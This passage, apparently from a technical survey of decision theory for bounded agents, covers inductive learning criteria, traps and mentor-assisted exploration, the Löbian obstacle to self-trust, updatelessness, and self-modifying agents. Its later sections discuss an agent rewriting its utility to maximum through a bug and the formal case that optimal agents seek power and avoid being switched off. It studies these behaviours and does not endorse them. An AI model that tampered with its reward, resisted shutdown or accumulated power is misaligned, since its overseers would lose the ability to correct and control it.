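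The theory imposes two requirements. The agent must not overestimate, which means that its average overestimate over $T$ decisions,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\text{estimate}_t - r_t\right)$$

must not stay above zero by any fixed amount as $T$ grows. And the agent needs evidence to go on *rejecting* a hypothesis, that is, to go on giving estimates below what the hypothesis promises. It gathers this evidence by following the recommendation in some set $M$ of decisions and keeping a *record*:

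$$\sum_{t\in M}\left(r_t - \text{promise}_t\right)$$

An agent may reject any hypothesis a finite number of times without a reason. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely many times, that hypothesis's record must fall without limit. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent must test such a hypothesis infinitely often, though the tests may become increasingly rare. An agent that meets both requirements is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA.

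Each requirement is easy to meet alone, since an agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0 and avoid rejecting anything by always estimating 1.

Consider a series of π bets. At decision $t$, the agent can take a sure payment $x_t$, which varies, or the value of the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. Suppose that nobody can predict these digits better than chance with the computation the agent has. Three hypotheses would then fare like this:

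| Recommends | Promises | Average change in record per test | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sure payment | $x_t$ | 0 | stop rejecting it |
| the digit | 0.49 | +0.01 | stop rejecting it |
| the digit | 0.90 | −0.40 | may reject it, but must keep testing |

The reward always equals what the hypothesis in the top row promises, so that hypothesis's record can't fall, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. The same argument applies to the promise of 0.49 and to every other promise below 0.5. In the limit, then, the agent must estimate at least the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. To do that, it must nearly always take the sure payment when $x_t$ is above 0.5 and the digit when $x_t$ is below 0.5, so an agent that has learned this takes the sure 0.6.

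The adversarial offer causes no contradiction here. A hypothesis that recommends the sure 0.5 and promises 0.5 is always accurate, so the agent must eventually earn 0.5 on average. The contrary option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to avoid it, without considering what it would have paid at other times. The five-and-ten problem also disappears if the agent faces it repeatedly. A proof doesn't allow the agent to permanently reject a hypothesis that promises $10 for taking the ten. To reject it, the agent would have to test it by taking the ten, and would then receive $10.

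### An auction among hypotheses

To show that such agents can exist, Oesterheld and colleagues build one that runs an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has run out can be tested again. In one suitable scheme, the *i*-th hypothesis on the list receives $1/(n i^2)$ at the *n*-th decision.

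The allowances determine how often the agent follows a bad hypothesis. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list promises 1 and always earns 0, while a reliable rival bids 0.6. The bad hypothesis wins each time its balance passes 0.6. This happens roughly 20 times in the first million decisions, and each gap between wins is about 80% as long as all the time before it, so the agent loses very little on average. But a hypothesis in tenth place would need about $10^{26}$ decisions to get its first win against the same rival, even if its promise were true.

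The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and far less than a logical inductor. It needs the extra time because otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different one and predict a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because it would never do what the hypothesis recommends.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a learner can favor a worse hypothesis if it ignores promises and compares only the average reward each hypothesis earned when tested. Suppose the agent picks a number from a set each round and receives that number as its reward. The first hypothesis always picks the largest number. The second picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and the largest otherwise. The first is better, but if the agent happens to test it only when the largest number is 0.5, and tests the second only when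 the options are 0.6 and 0.9, the first averages 0.5 and the second 0.6. Promises correct for this because the first hypothesis can promise 0.5 in a poor round and 0.9 in a good one.

### What such agents earn

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an agent can efficiently identify, at each decision, an option whose reward is at least some known amount, then a BRIA's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those amounts. So no one can drain money from a BRIA in the long run by offering it a series of bad bets.

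A similar result covers options with random payoffs, including payoffs that are fully determined but that the agent can't predict better than chance. If the agent can efficiently calculate the average payoff, it will come to earn at least that average. Suppose an agent faces a long series of simulator problems where the simulations are now too long to finish but the signal still arrives after ten steps. A hypothesis can recommend the long plan after a favourable signal, promising just under 0.75, and otherwise recommend the safe plan, promising 0.6. A BRIA that considers this hypothesis will come to average at least 0.675. However, the theory limits how long a hypothesis may run without subtracting anything for computation within that limit, such as the ten steps here.

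Two BRIAs that play a game repeatedly can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, and in the long run each always averages at least what it could guarantee. They can even learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each aims only at the reward for the current round. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.7, mutual defection gives each 0.3, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 1. Both agents cooperate in most rounds and estimate their reward at 0.6. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 1, each agent has to test it because the prediction is higher than its estimate. The proof constructs the agents so that each tests the hypothesis only in rounds when the other also defects. Each test then yields 0.3, which lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.7, and both agents can keep rejecting it.

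The criterion allows such tests even though they are hardly representative. It also allows two agents to defect nearly all the time, so the theory shows which outcomes BRIAs could settle on but doesn't predict which one they will reach.

Many learning theorists would instead judge an agent by its *regret*, meaning how much more reward it could have received by acting differently. Low regret can favour the wrong behaviour when rewards depend on a prediction of the agent. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent takes option 1. That option gives a reward of 0.25 + 0.5*p*, and option 2 gives 0.25*p* more. An agent certain to take option 1 receives 0.75 but could have had 1, so its regret is 0.25. An agent certain to take option 2 receives only 0.25 but has no regret, because both options give 0.25. A BRIA that doesn't randomise learns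 to take option 1, since it does receive the 0.75 that a hypothesis promised for doing so. Philosophers disagree about the right choice in such problems, but it would be odd to recommend option 2 when it leaves the agent with a third as much reward.

### One decision at a time

A BRIA learns to choose whatever gives the highest reward at the present decision, regardless of the effect on later decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues state that this is the scope of their theory. It severely limits the theory's use for long-horizon planning. A BRIA in the courier's place (with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) would learn to choose as she did with a planning horizon of one step and a cut-off estimate of zero. It would learn to always deliver on a low battery and never stop to charge.

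One could treat a whole shift as a single decision, where the courier picks a policy and collects the total at the end. This would work for a courier with thousands of similar shifts ahead of her. But an agent with one ten-year project would make only one such decision, and the theory gives no guarantee about any single decision. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest in a footnote that auctions in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions could optimise across them, but they don't develop the idea.

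### Tests that cannot be repeated

The duty to test is more worrying. Suppose that at every decision one of the options would permanently disable the agent, leaving it with a reward of 0 from then on. Some simple program recommends that option and estimates its reward at 1. The agent rejects this program as long as its own estimates stay below 1, so it must eventually test the program by taking the option, and a single test disables the agent permanently.

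The disabled agent can still satisfy the criterion, because it estimates rewards close to 0 and every hypothesis that promises much more turns out to be wrong. The theorem about sure payoffs also still holds, because the sure 0.6 is no longer available. A designer could leave dangerous hypotheses out of the set or put them far down the list, but she would have to recognise them first.

Most theories of learning from experience share a weakness, and some form of it is unavoidable. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one world, action *a* earns 1 at every step, and action *b* leads to a *trap*, a state that pays 0 forever. In the other world, the actions are swapped. If an agent that doesn't know which world it is in starts with *a* with probability *q* and *b* otherwise, it loses everything with probability 1 − *q* in the first world and *q* in the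 second. So in at least one world, it loses at least half of the possible reward on average. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a similar case the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Theorists usually avoid this result by assuming that traps don't exist or that something periodically resets the agent to its starting state. They may also judge the agent only by what it can still achieve from its current position. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses such a standard. It calls an agent *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the agent eventually does about as well as any agent could from the same position. An agent in a trap automatically meets this standard because no other action would improve its results.

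Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this lenient standard is dangerous. Suppose the agent tries some course of action seven times, gets poor results, and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that looks the same so far, but in which the eighth try brings the highest possible reward forever. To do well in that environment too, the agent has to make the eighth try, and by the same argument a ninth, so it tries everything infinitely often. If each try of some course has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries, and it can't survive forever. The agent escapes only if it can no longer be destroyed, which Cohen and colleagues count as being incapacitated, because an agent with real power could normally destroy itself. The proof assumes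 that the true environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever, but all the asymptotically optimal agents known to them would be destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the uncertain action at the start. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date will ever come is below 1%, and another try is worth less than the 0.5 it would give up. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable because exploration can be dangerous. The agent's safety then depends on its initial probabilities, and an agent that starts out too confident that an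 action is harmless will still take it.

### Learning from someone who knows the traps

Kosoy's solution is to give the agent an adviser. At each step, the agent can act for itself or delegate the step to the adviser and watch what the adviser does. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's habits, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while.
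2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, it treats the action as safe and takes it.
3. If not, it delegates.
4. It updates its probabilities on everything it sees, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

Without the last rule, the agent might keep delegating because of a very unlikely danger, but the rule also creates a small risk that the agent will drop the true hypothesis.

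Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and the number of delegations roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, where γ is the discount factor. The number of steps that matter to the agent is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$. Ignoring constants, 10,000 steps give 1,000 units of regret and 10 delegations, while 100 million steps give a million units of regret and 100 delegations, so the share of reward lost falls from 10% to 1%.

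The constants are large, however. The bound on regret also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so it is a thousand times higher with 100 hypotheses than with one. Even if every other constant were 1, the bound would then guarantee nothing unless the agent's horizon exceeded a trillion steps. This is only an upper bound, so the agent may do much better in practice.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, that the true hypothesis is on the list, and that the designer sets the algorithm's parameters for a known discount factor. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least some small probability of taking the best action in every state. The adviser can otherwise be mediocre, and the agent can eventually do much better.

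Cohen and colleagues relax some of these assumptions with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor and asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In any computable environment, Mentee comes to perform at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. But like AIXI, it is an idealised Bayesian agent with hypotheses about every computable environment.

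In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe and can ask a mentor for help. They multiply its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because one catastrophe is final. An agent with a 99.9% chance per round has only about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 rounds. They show that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it safely, and the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero.

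The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments with infinitely many states. Their agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. This requires a measure of how similar two states are, and what the agent learns in one state must carry over to similar ones. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a poor mentor makes it weak.

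Their guarantee also weakens quickly when describing a state takes many numbers. For *n* numbers, the bound on regret grows with time $T$ as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. To halve the bound on its average regret per step, the agent needs 16 times as long when *n* is 1 and about four million times as long when *n* is 10.

### Caution without a mentor

An agent without a mentor can sometimes protect itself by declining to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies choices in which a single action can do unlimited harm and the agent may abstain. It proves two impossibility results about the need for caution and its limits, and gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret falls to zero as long as the agent's situations keep coming from the same distribution. This guarantee doesn't cover many long plans, which often lead the agent into situations unlike any it has met before.

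Kosoy has also helped to develop *infra-Bayesianism*, in which an agent can consider a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and picks the policy with the best worst case. In the simulator problem, an agent that thought the share of good endings could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 would value the long plan at 0.3 and take the safe plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this approach in simulated worlds that may contain a trap. Bayesian agents that started with the false belief that the world was mostly safe kept choosing a high-reward option that was trapped, and often ended in catastrophe, while the infra-Bayesian agent avoided it. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it substantially more regret than the Bayesian agents. Which approach does better therefore depends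 on how common traps are, and an agent in a new environment may not know that.

Most of this work concerns empirical uncertainty. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but the theory assumes it can work out what each hypothesis implies. For example, Kosoy's agent needs the best policy under every hypothesis. Backward induction could compute these policies for a problem with few states, but hardly for planning a courier's delivery of forty parcels.

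By contrast, an agent that faces the simulator problem with an irreversible long plan knows its environment exactly but hasn't worked out how the plan ends. A mentor could help only by having run the simulation or having good judgement about similar ones. Unlike a learner in an unknown world, the agent can run the simulation, or practise on thousands of others, without carrying out any of the plans. A BRIA's hypotheses may use such practice runs to make better promises, but the criterion counts only rewards the agent has received, so it still requires tests in the real world.

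## Planning around one's own later reasoning

The agents in the previous section learn to make each decision well in isolation, but a long plan relies on decisions the agent will make later, after more thought. A courier starting a ten-day tour knows which towns she will visit but not which streets she will take on the eighth day. An agent that replans after every step leaves nearly all its decisions until later. To judge a long plan, the agent needs some estimate of how good those later decisions will be.

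### Trusting a decision one cannot predict

In 1997 the IBM chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that they relied on the more abstract belief that it would choose moves that helped it win. They had good reason to think so because they knew how the program searched the game tree.

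An agent must reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015). *Vingean reflection* is this kind of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor, including one's own later self.

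Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual theory of expected utility doesn't account for an agent's trust in its own later reasoning. A Bayesian planner with unlimited computation already has a complete policy, so it can work out its later choices exactly and doesn't need such trust. By contrast, before an agent in the simulator problem at *c* = 0.006 runs its ten steps, it has to trust its decision rule without knowing which plan the rule will recommend. It does know that it will take the long plan only after a favourable signal, and that its choice will then be worth 0.75 on average.

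### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

This kind of trust is surprisingly hard to justify by proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent with a safe default action and a clever but not fully trusted component, the *suggester*. The suggester proposes other actions, each with a formal proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks each proof and takes the action only if the proof is valid.

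Suppose the suggester proposes that the agent replace itself with a successor of the same design, which uses the same proof system *T*. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will depart from its default only if it has a proof in *T* that the new action is at least as good.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its default.

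A designer who believes in *T* can accept this argument, and presumably chose the design because of it. But the agent has to prove every step inside *T*, and it can't prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, which also explains the error of the agent choosing between the five and the ten, *T* can prove "if *T* proves this claim, then the claim is true" only for claims it can already prove. To prove step 2, the agent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action open to its successor is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible action. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle*, a name they take from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

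In the simulator problem, an agent might intend to take the long plan tomorrow if it has a proof by then that the simulation ends well. To approve this today, it wants to prove "if there is a proof that the simulation ends well, then it does". If the simulation ends badly, no consistent *T* can prove this statement. If the simulation ends well, *T* can prove the statement, but only because *T* can also prove that the simulation ends well, and the agent wanted to leave that calculation until tomorrow.

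Delegating is harder than approving a single action. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent that delegates must endorse every judgement its delegate might make, and that by Löb's theorem it can't do this even for its own present reasoning. The difficulty also affects theories that don't involve proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on a few standard logics of knowledge or belief, which become inconsistent once agents can form sentences that refer to their own knowledge. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the contradiction.

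### Putting things off forever

Adding step 2 to *T* as an axiom would make *T* inconsistent, because *T* would then prove that it never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any system that proves this about itself is inconsistent.

The axiom also leads to bad decisions. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

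An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, presses the button immediately because it can't prove that waiting is safe. So the obstacle that keeps an agent from approving a sound successor also keeps it from procrastinating, and a good solution would have to let the agent approve sound successors without letting it procrastinate.

Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. In one, the agent uses a series of proof systems in which $T_0$ is ZFC and each $T_{n+1}$ adds to $T_n$ the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve any more successors.

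The other solution is an endless series in which each system justifies trust in the next one *up*, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The trust extends only to claims that an agent can check one case at a time, such as "for every *l*, the system does not destroy the world at any time up to step *l*". If utility is bounded, discounted and computable, "this action is at least as good as the default" can also take that form, because the agent can bound the utility of everything after step *l*.

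Both solutions require only that a successor does at least as well as a default. Finding the best successor is harder. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a *Gödel machine*, which rewrites itself once it proves that rewriting is better than not rewriting. But the machine can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. If it were, the machine might "prove" anything and happen to adopt the best possible policy even without the rewrite. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than not rewriting.

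The simplest objection is that people manage without such proofs. A courier relies on tomorrow's judgement without having proved anything about it. In its summary, MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defends proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor. Fallenstein and Soares add that the problem isn't limited to proofs. A system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. This is decent evidence that some version of the problem will remain even without the proof formalism, but little evidence that it will trouble agents whose confidence in themselves comes from their past record.

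A designer who stays outside a self-modifying program can still use proofs to reason about it. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that if every change a program makes to itself must come with a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. Löb's theorem limits only what a proof checker's own logic can establish about itself, so it doesn't prevent the designer from trusting the checker.

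### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers what self-trust would mean for a reasoner that can be persuaded by arguments weaker than proofs. A self-trusting reasoner of this kind would change its mind on learning that a good argument exists, even without seeing it. The paper leaves open how to build one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related property for logical inductors, whose probabilities are prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit.

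"Logical Induction" shows that a logical inductor's price for a statement, which serves as its probability, approaches the price it expects to give later. In the simulator problem, the agent expects its probability to move to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance, and its present 0.5 is the average. An agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident now.

The *self-trust theorem* goes further. Let $P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)$ be the price that the inductor will give statement $\varphi_n$ on a later day $f(n)$. Then

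$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\right] \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\left[I_n\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day *n*, and $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. $I_n$ is 0 if the later price will not exceed $p_n$, 1 if it will exceed $p_n$ by at least a small margin $\delta_n$, and between 0 and 1 if it will exceed $p_n$ by less than $\delta_n$. The symbol $\gtrsim_n$ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

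Roughly, if the inductor asks how likely a statement is, supposing that it will later give it more than 95%, it answers with at least 95%. It may do so even if it now considers the statement unlikely. The theorem has these conditions:

- An efficient program must be able to write down the statements and the margins, and the margins must be above zero.
- An efficient method must be able to calculate each threshold $p_n$, though it may use the inductor's own prices.
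- The later day must come after day *n*, and calculating which day it is must take time at most polynomial in $f(n)$.
- The axioms must be consistent and strong enough to describe computations, including the inductor's own.

The margin is needed for statements that refer to the inductor. Let $\varphi_n$ be "the price of this statement on day $f(n)$ will be below 0.5". If the later price is exactly 0.5, the statement is false, so the inductor shouldn't trust that price. The theorem would therefore fail for such statements if the cut-off were sharp. A gradual cut-off allows the inductor to distrust a price of exactly 0.5 and still assign the statement a probability of roughly 0.5 given only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5.

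The theorem covers only the inductor's own later prices, not those of a successor that runs a different program. Like the other results about logical inductors, it guarantees nothing by any particular day. It also doesn't cover actions. An inductor may rightly expect its later probabilities to be accurate while the agent that uses them has a bad decision rule, such as one that takes the five-dollar bill. The agent may also have acquired a new goal by then, and accurate beliefs would help it pursue that goal just as well. An agent that plans around its later self therefore needs separate grounds for trusting that self's choices and aims.

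### The value of waiting

Suppose an agent faces the simulator problem today at *c* = 0.006, but knows that a faster machine will soon bring *c* down to 0.001. Today its best policy is to run ten steps and follow the signal, which nets 0.615. On the new machine a full run will cost 0.04, so it can run all 40 steps and net 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.76. Waiting is therefore worth up to 0.145. (Running the ten steps today and then deciding whether to wait doesn't improve on this, because the early steps are expensive and the new machine could have done them for a sixth of the price.)

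A perfect-foresight planner already knows how the simulation ends, and a Bayesian planner with unlimited computation never gains from extra time to think, so neither would give up anything to wait. Neither model can therefore explain an agent that gives up something of value merely to postpone a choice until thinking takes fewer resources.

Several things can reduce the value of waiting:

- If the faster machine arrives only with probability *q*, and the agent otherwise chooses at the old price, waiting is worth 0.145*q*. If the delay itself costs 0.05, the agent should wait only if *q* is above about 0.34.
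- If both plans might disappear in the meantime, the agent should wait only if the chance of this is below about 19%, since 0.81 × 0.76 is roughly 0.615.
- The agent may also doubt its later self. If there is some chance that the later agent will pursue another goal and earn nothing by the present one, the arithmetic is the same, and the limit is again about 19%.

In the last case, the self-trust theorem supports the assumption that later probabilities will be better, but most of the 0.145 also depends on the later agent running the simulation and acting on the answer, which the theorem does not establish.

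### Commitments made before the calculation

Delaying a decision in order to think has a drawback when other agents respond to what one will do afterwards. For example, two delivery companies might each use a software agent that can read the other's program. The map already determines which agent will have a much longer round tomorrow, but neither has done the calculation, and each gives itself a 50% chance. The agent with the longer round will fail to deliver five parcels unless the other helps, and helping will cause the other to fail to deliver two of its own.

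Before the calculation, a promise of mutual help is worth an expected 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 parcels to each agent. After it, the agent with the shorter round would lose two parcels by helping and gain nothing. If that agent decides afresh then, it won't help. The other agent can see this in the first agent's program and has no reason to promise help in return, so neither gets the expected gain of 1.5 parcels.

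An *updateless* agent avoids this. It chooses the rule for responding to new information that looks best given what it knew beforehand, and then follows that rule. *Logical updatelessness* applies the same approach to facts that the agent learns by thinking. The agent can still use what it learns. In the simulator problem, an updateless agent would choose the rule "run ten steps, then follow the signal" in advance, which nets the same 0.615 as deciding afresh after the signal. Updatelessness and deciding afresh conflict only when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in a case that may not arise.

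A signed contract with a penalty would also solve the couriers' problem. The case is harder when an agent has already done the calculation, for some other reason, before it first hears of the arrangement. It is then unclear whether the agent should keep a promise that it never made but would have made.

The argument for keeping it is that agents that do so gain an average of 1.5 parcels per map over many such maps. An agent that decides afresh would also have reason, before calculating, to rewrite itself to stop doing so, and a decision rule that its own user has reason to discard seems defective.

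But the 50% reflected only the agent's uncertainty about the result of a calculation. A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, but the other agent could never have had the shorter round on this map. The helper gives up two real parcels for the sake of a case that was always impossible, though the agent had no way of knowing this at the time.

The agent's earlier beliefs may also be inaccurate, since a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Suppose an agent's early price implied a 99% chance that it would be the one in need of help. It would then be willing to make any promise that required it to give up fewer than 495 parcels in the other case. If the promise requires 400 parcels and the true frequency is 50%, keeping it loses the agent an average of 197.5 parcels each time. An agent that revises its commitments as it learns would notice the mistake.

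Choosing the rule also takes a lot of work, which the agent must do when it has done the least thinking. Ten yes-or-no discoveries lead to 1,024 possible situations, and with two possible actions in each, there are about $10^{308}$ rules. The agent must also decide which earlier state of knowledge to judge the rules from. If it knew almost no mathematics in that state, it may be unable to understand the arrangement at all, and there is no agreed principle for picking a later one.

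An agent seems to have good reason to keep a commitment if its probabilities were sensible when it made the commitment and the other party actually responds to its policy, as in the couriers' example. The case is much weaker for a promise the agent never made but later concludes its earlier, more ignorant self would have made.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can change its own program can directly commit its later self to a course of action, but it can also ruin that later self. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) make this argument precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step, their agent picks both an ordinary action and the policy or utility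 function it will use from the next step onwards.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent predicts how its modified self would behave and scores the results with its current utility function. An agent that fails the first condition predicts the future as though its present policy would continue, so it sees no harm in a disastrous rewrite. The paper illustrates the second condition with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers, because of a bug, a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. If the agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then, it will prefer that command to any chess move.

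For agents that meet both conditions, Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying. The agent may still rewrite its code, for instance to run faster, but its later behaviour is as good by its original goal as if it hadn't. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The agent starts with a policy that maximises expected utility perfectly, given its beliefs.
- Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a constant factor γ.
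- Neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about its environment depend on the modifications themselves, so rewriting is neither rewarded nor punished.
- The agent can make any modification at any time.

The perfect maximiser is also an odd subject for a theory of self-improvement, since unlimited computation leaves it with little to improve. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption that the agent is perfect and keep the others. They also assume that no human corrects the agent, that the agent is separate from its environment, and that its errors have a fixed maximum size. They measure misalignment at step *t* as the value the agent could obtain from then on but won't, judged by its original goals.

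Their main result concerns an *ε-optimiser*, an agent whose choice at the start is worth at most ε less than the best one. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step *t* counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1, so an agent that is allowed an error of ε at step 1 can accept a loss of $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step *t*. With γ = 0.9, everything from step 45 onwards is worth slightly less than 0.1 to the agent at step 1. If ε is 0.1, the agent can adopt a program that behaves perfectly for 44 steps and as badly as possible from then on.

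Limited knowledge is different. An agent may have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs, but still choose perfectly by its own lights. Such an agent never adopts a program that looks worse to it, so its losses don't grow. With γ = 0.9 and a maximum possible value of 10, the formulas of Tětek and colleagues give these limits:

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
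| Choice up to 0.1 below the best | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Utility wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A constant loss can still be large. An agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the right one is 0.99 can lose about 87 of a possible 100, with or without self-modification.

The top row applies to agents with bounded computation, because they fail to find the best action even when their beliefs and goals are right. The growth is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say it needn't happen to every such agent. It matters if the designer chose a small γ only to make planning easier, as there is reason to do when the agent's model is unreliable. It wouldn't matter to someone who truly cared as little about later steps as a small γ implies. With γ = 0.99, the limit takes about 690 steps to reach the maximum instead of 45.

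The loss also depends on when the limit on errors applies. Even a fixed program could behave well for 44 steps and badly afterwards. The loss grows because the limit covers only the agent's initial judgement, and self-modification lets that judgement determine everything that follows. If every later version also had to come within 0.1 of the best available value, the loss would never exceed 0.1. But someone outside would have to enforce that requirement, and the model excludes human correction. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew how error-prone it was would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but they note that its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

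## What each model of the agent predicts about power-seeking

Money, time and computing power help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore argued that intelligent agents with very different aims would tend to acquire such things and to avoid being switched off, a claim known as the *instrumental convergence* thesis. If it holds for AI systems, they might take power from people even though nobody gave them that aim. The best-known formal argument for the thesis assumes an agent that plans perfectly, so its predictions may be wrong for an agent that has to stop thinking early.

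### Optimal policies and open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, all fully visible. They treat the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. Draw a reward function $R$ at random, and let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the value of state $s$ under the best policy for that reward function. Then

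$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula leaves out $R(s)$, the reward for already being in $s$, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction converts the total into an average reward per step. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads, on average, to states with more power than the alternative does.

Their main example is a small graph. Picture it as a robot at a junction with three choices:

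- It can switch itself off for good.
- It can go left, to a room where it can stay. A cupboard opens off this room, but the robot has to leave the cupboard as soon as it has entered.
- It can go right, to two connected rooms, and stay in either.

Suppose each place has a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot's power is 0.50 once it is off, 0.59 in the left-hand room and 0.67 in a right-hand room. When it is off, it gets that state's reward, which averages 0.5. On the right it can settle in the better of two rooms, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages two thirds. The left also has two places, but if the cupboard is the better one, the robot can be there only every other step.

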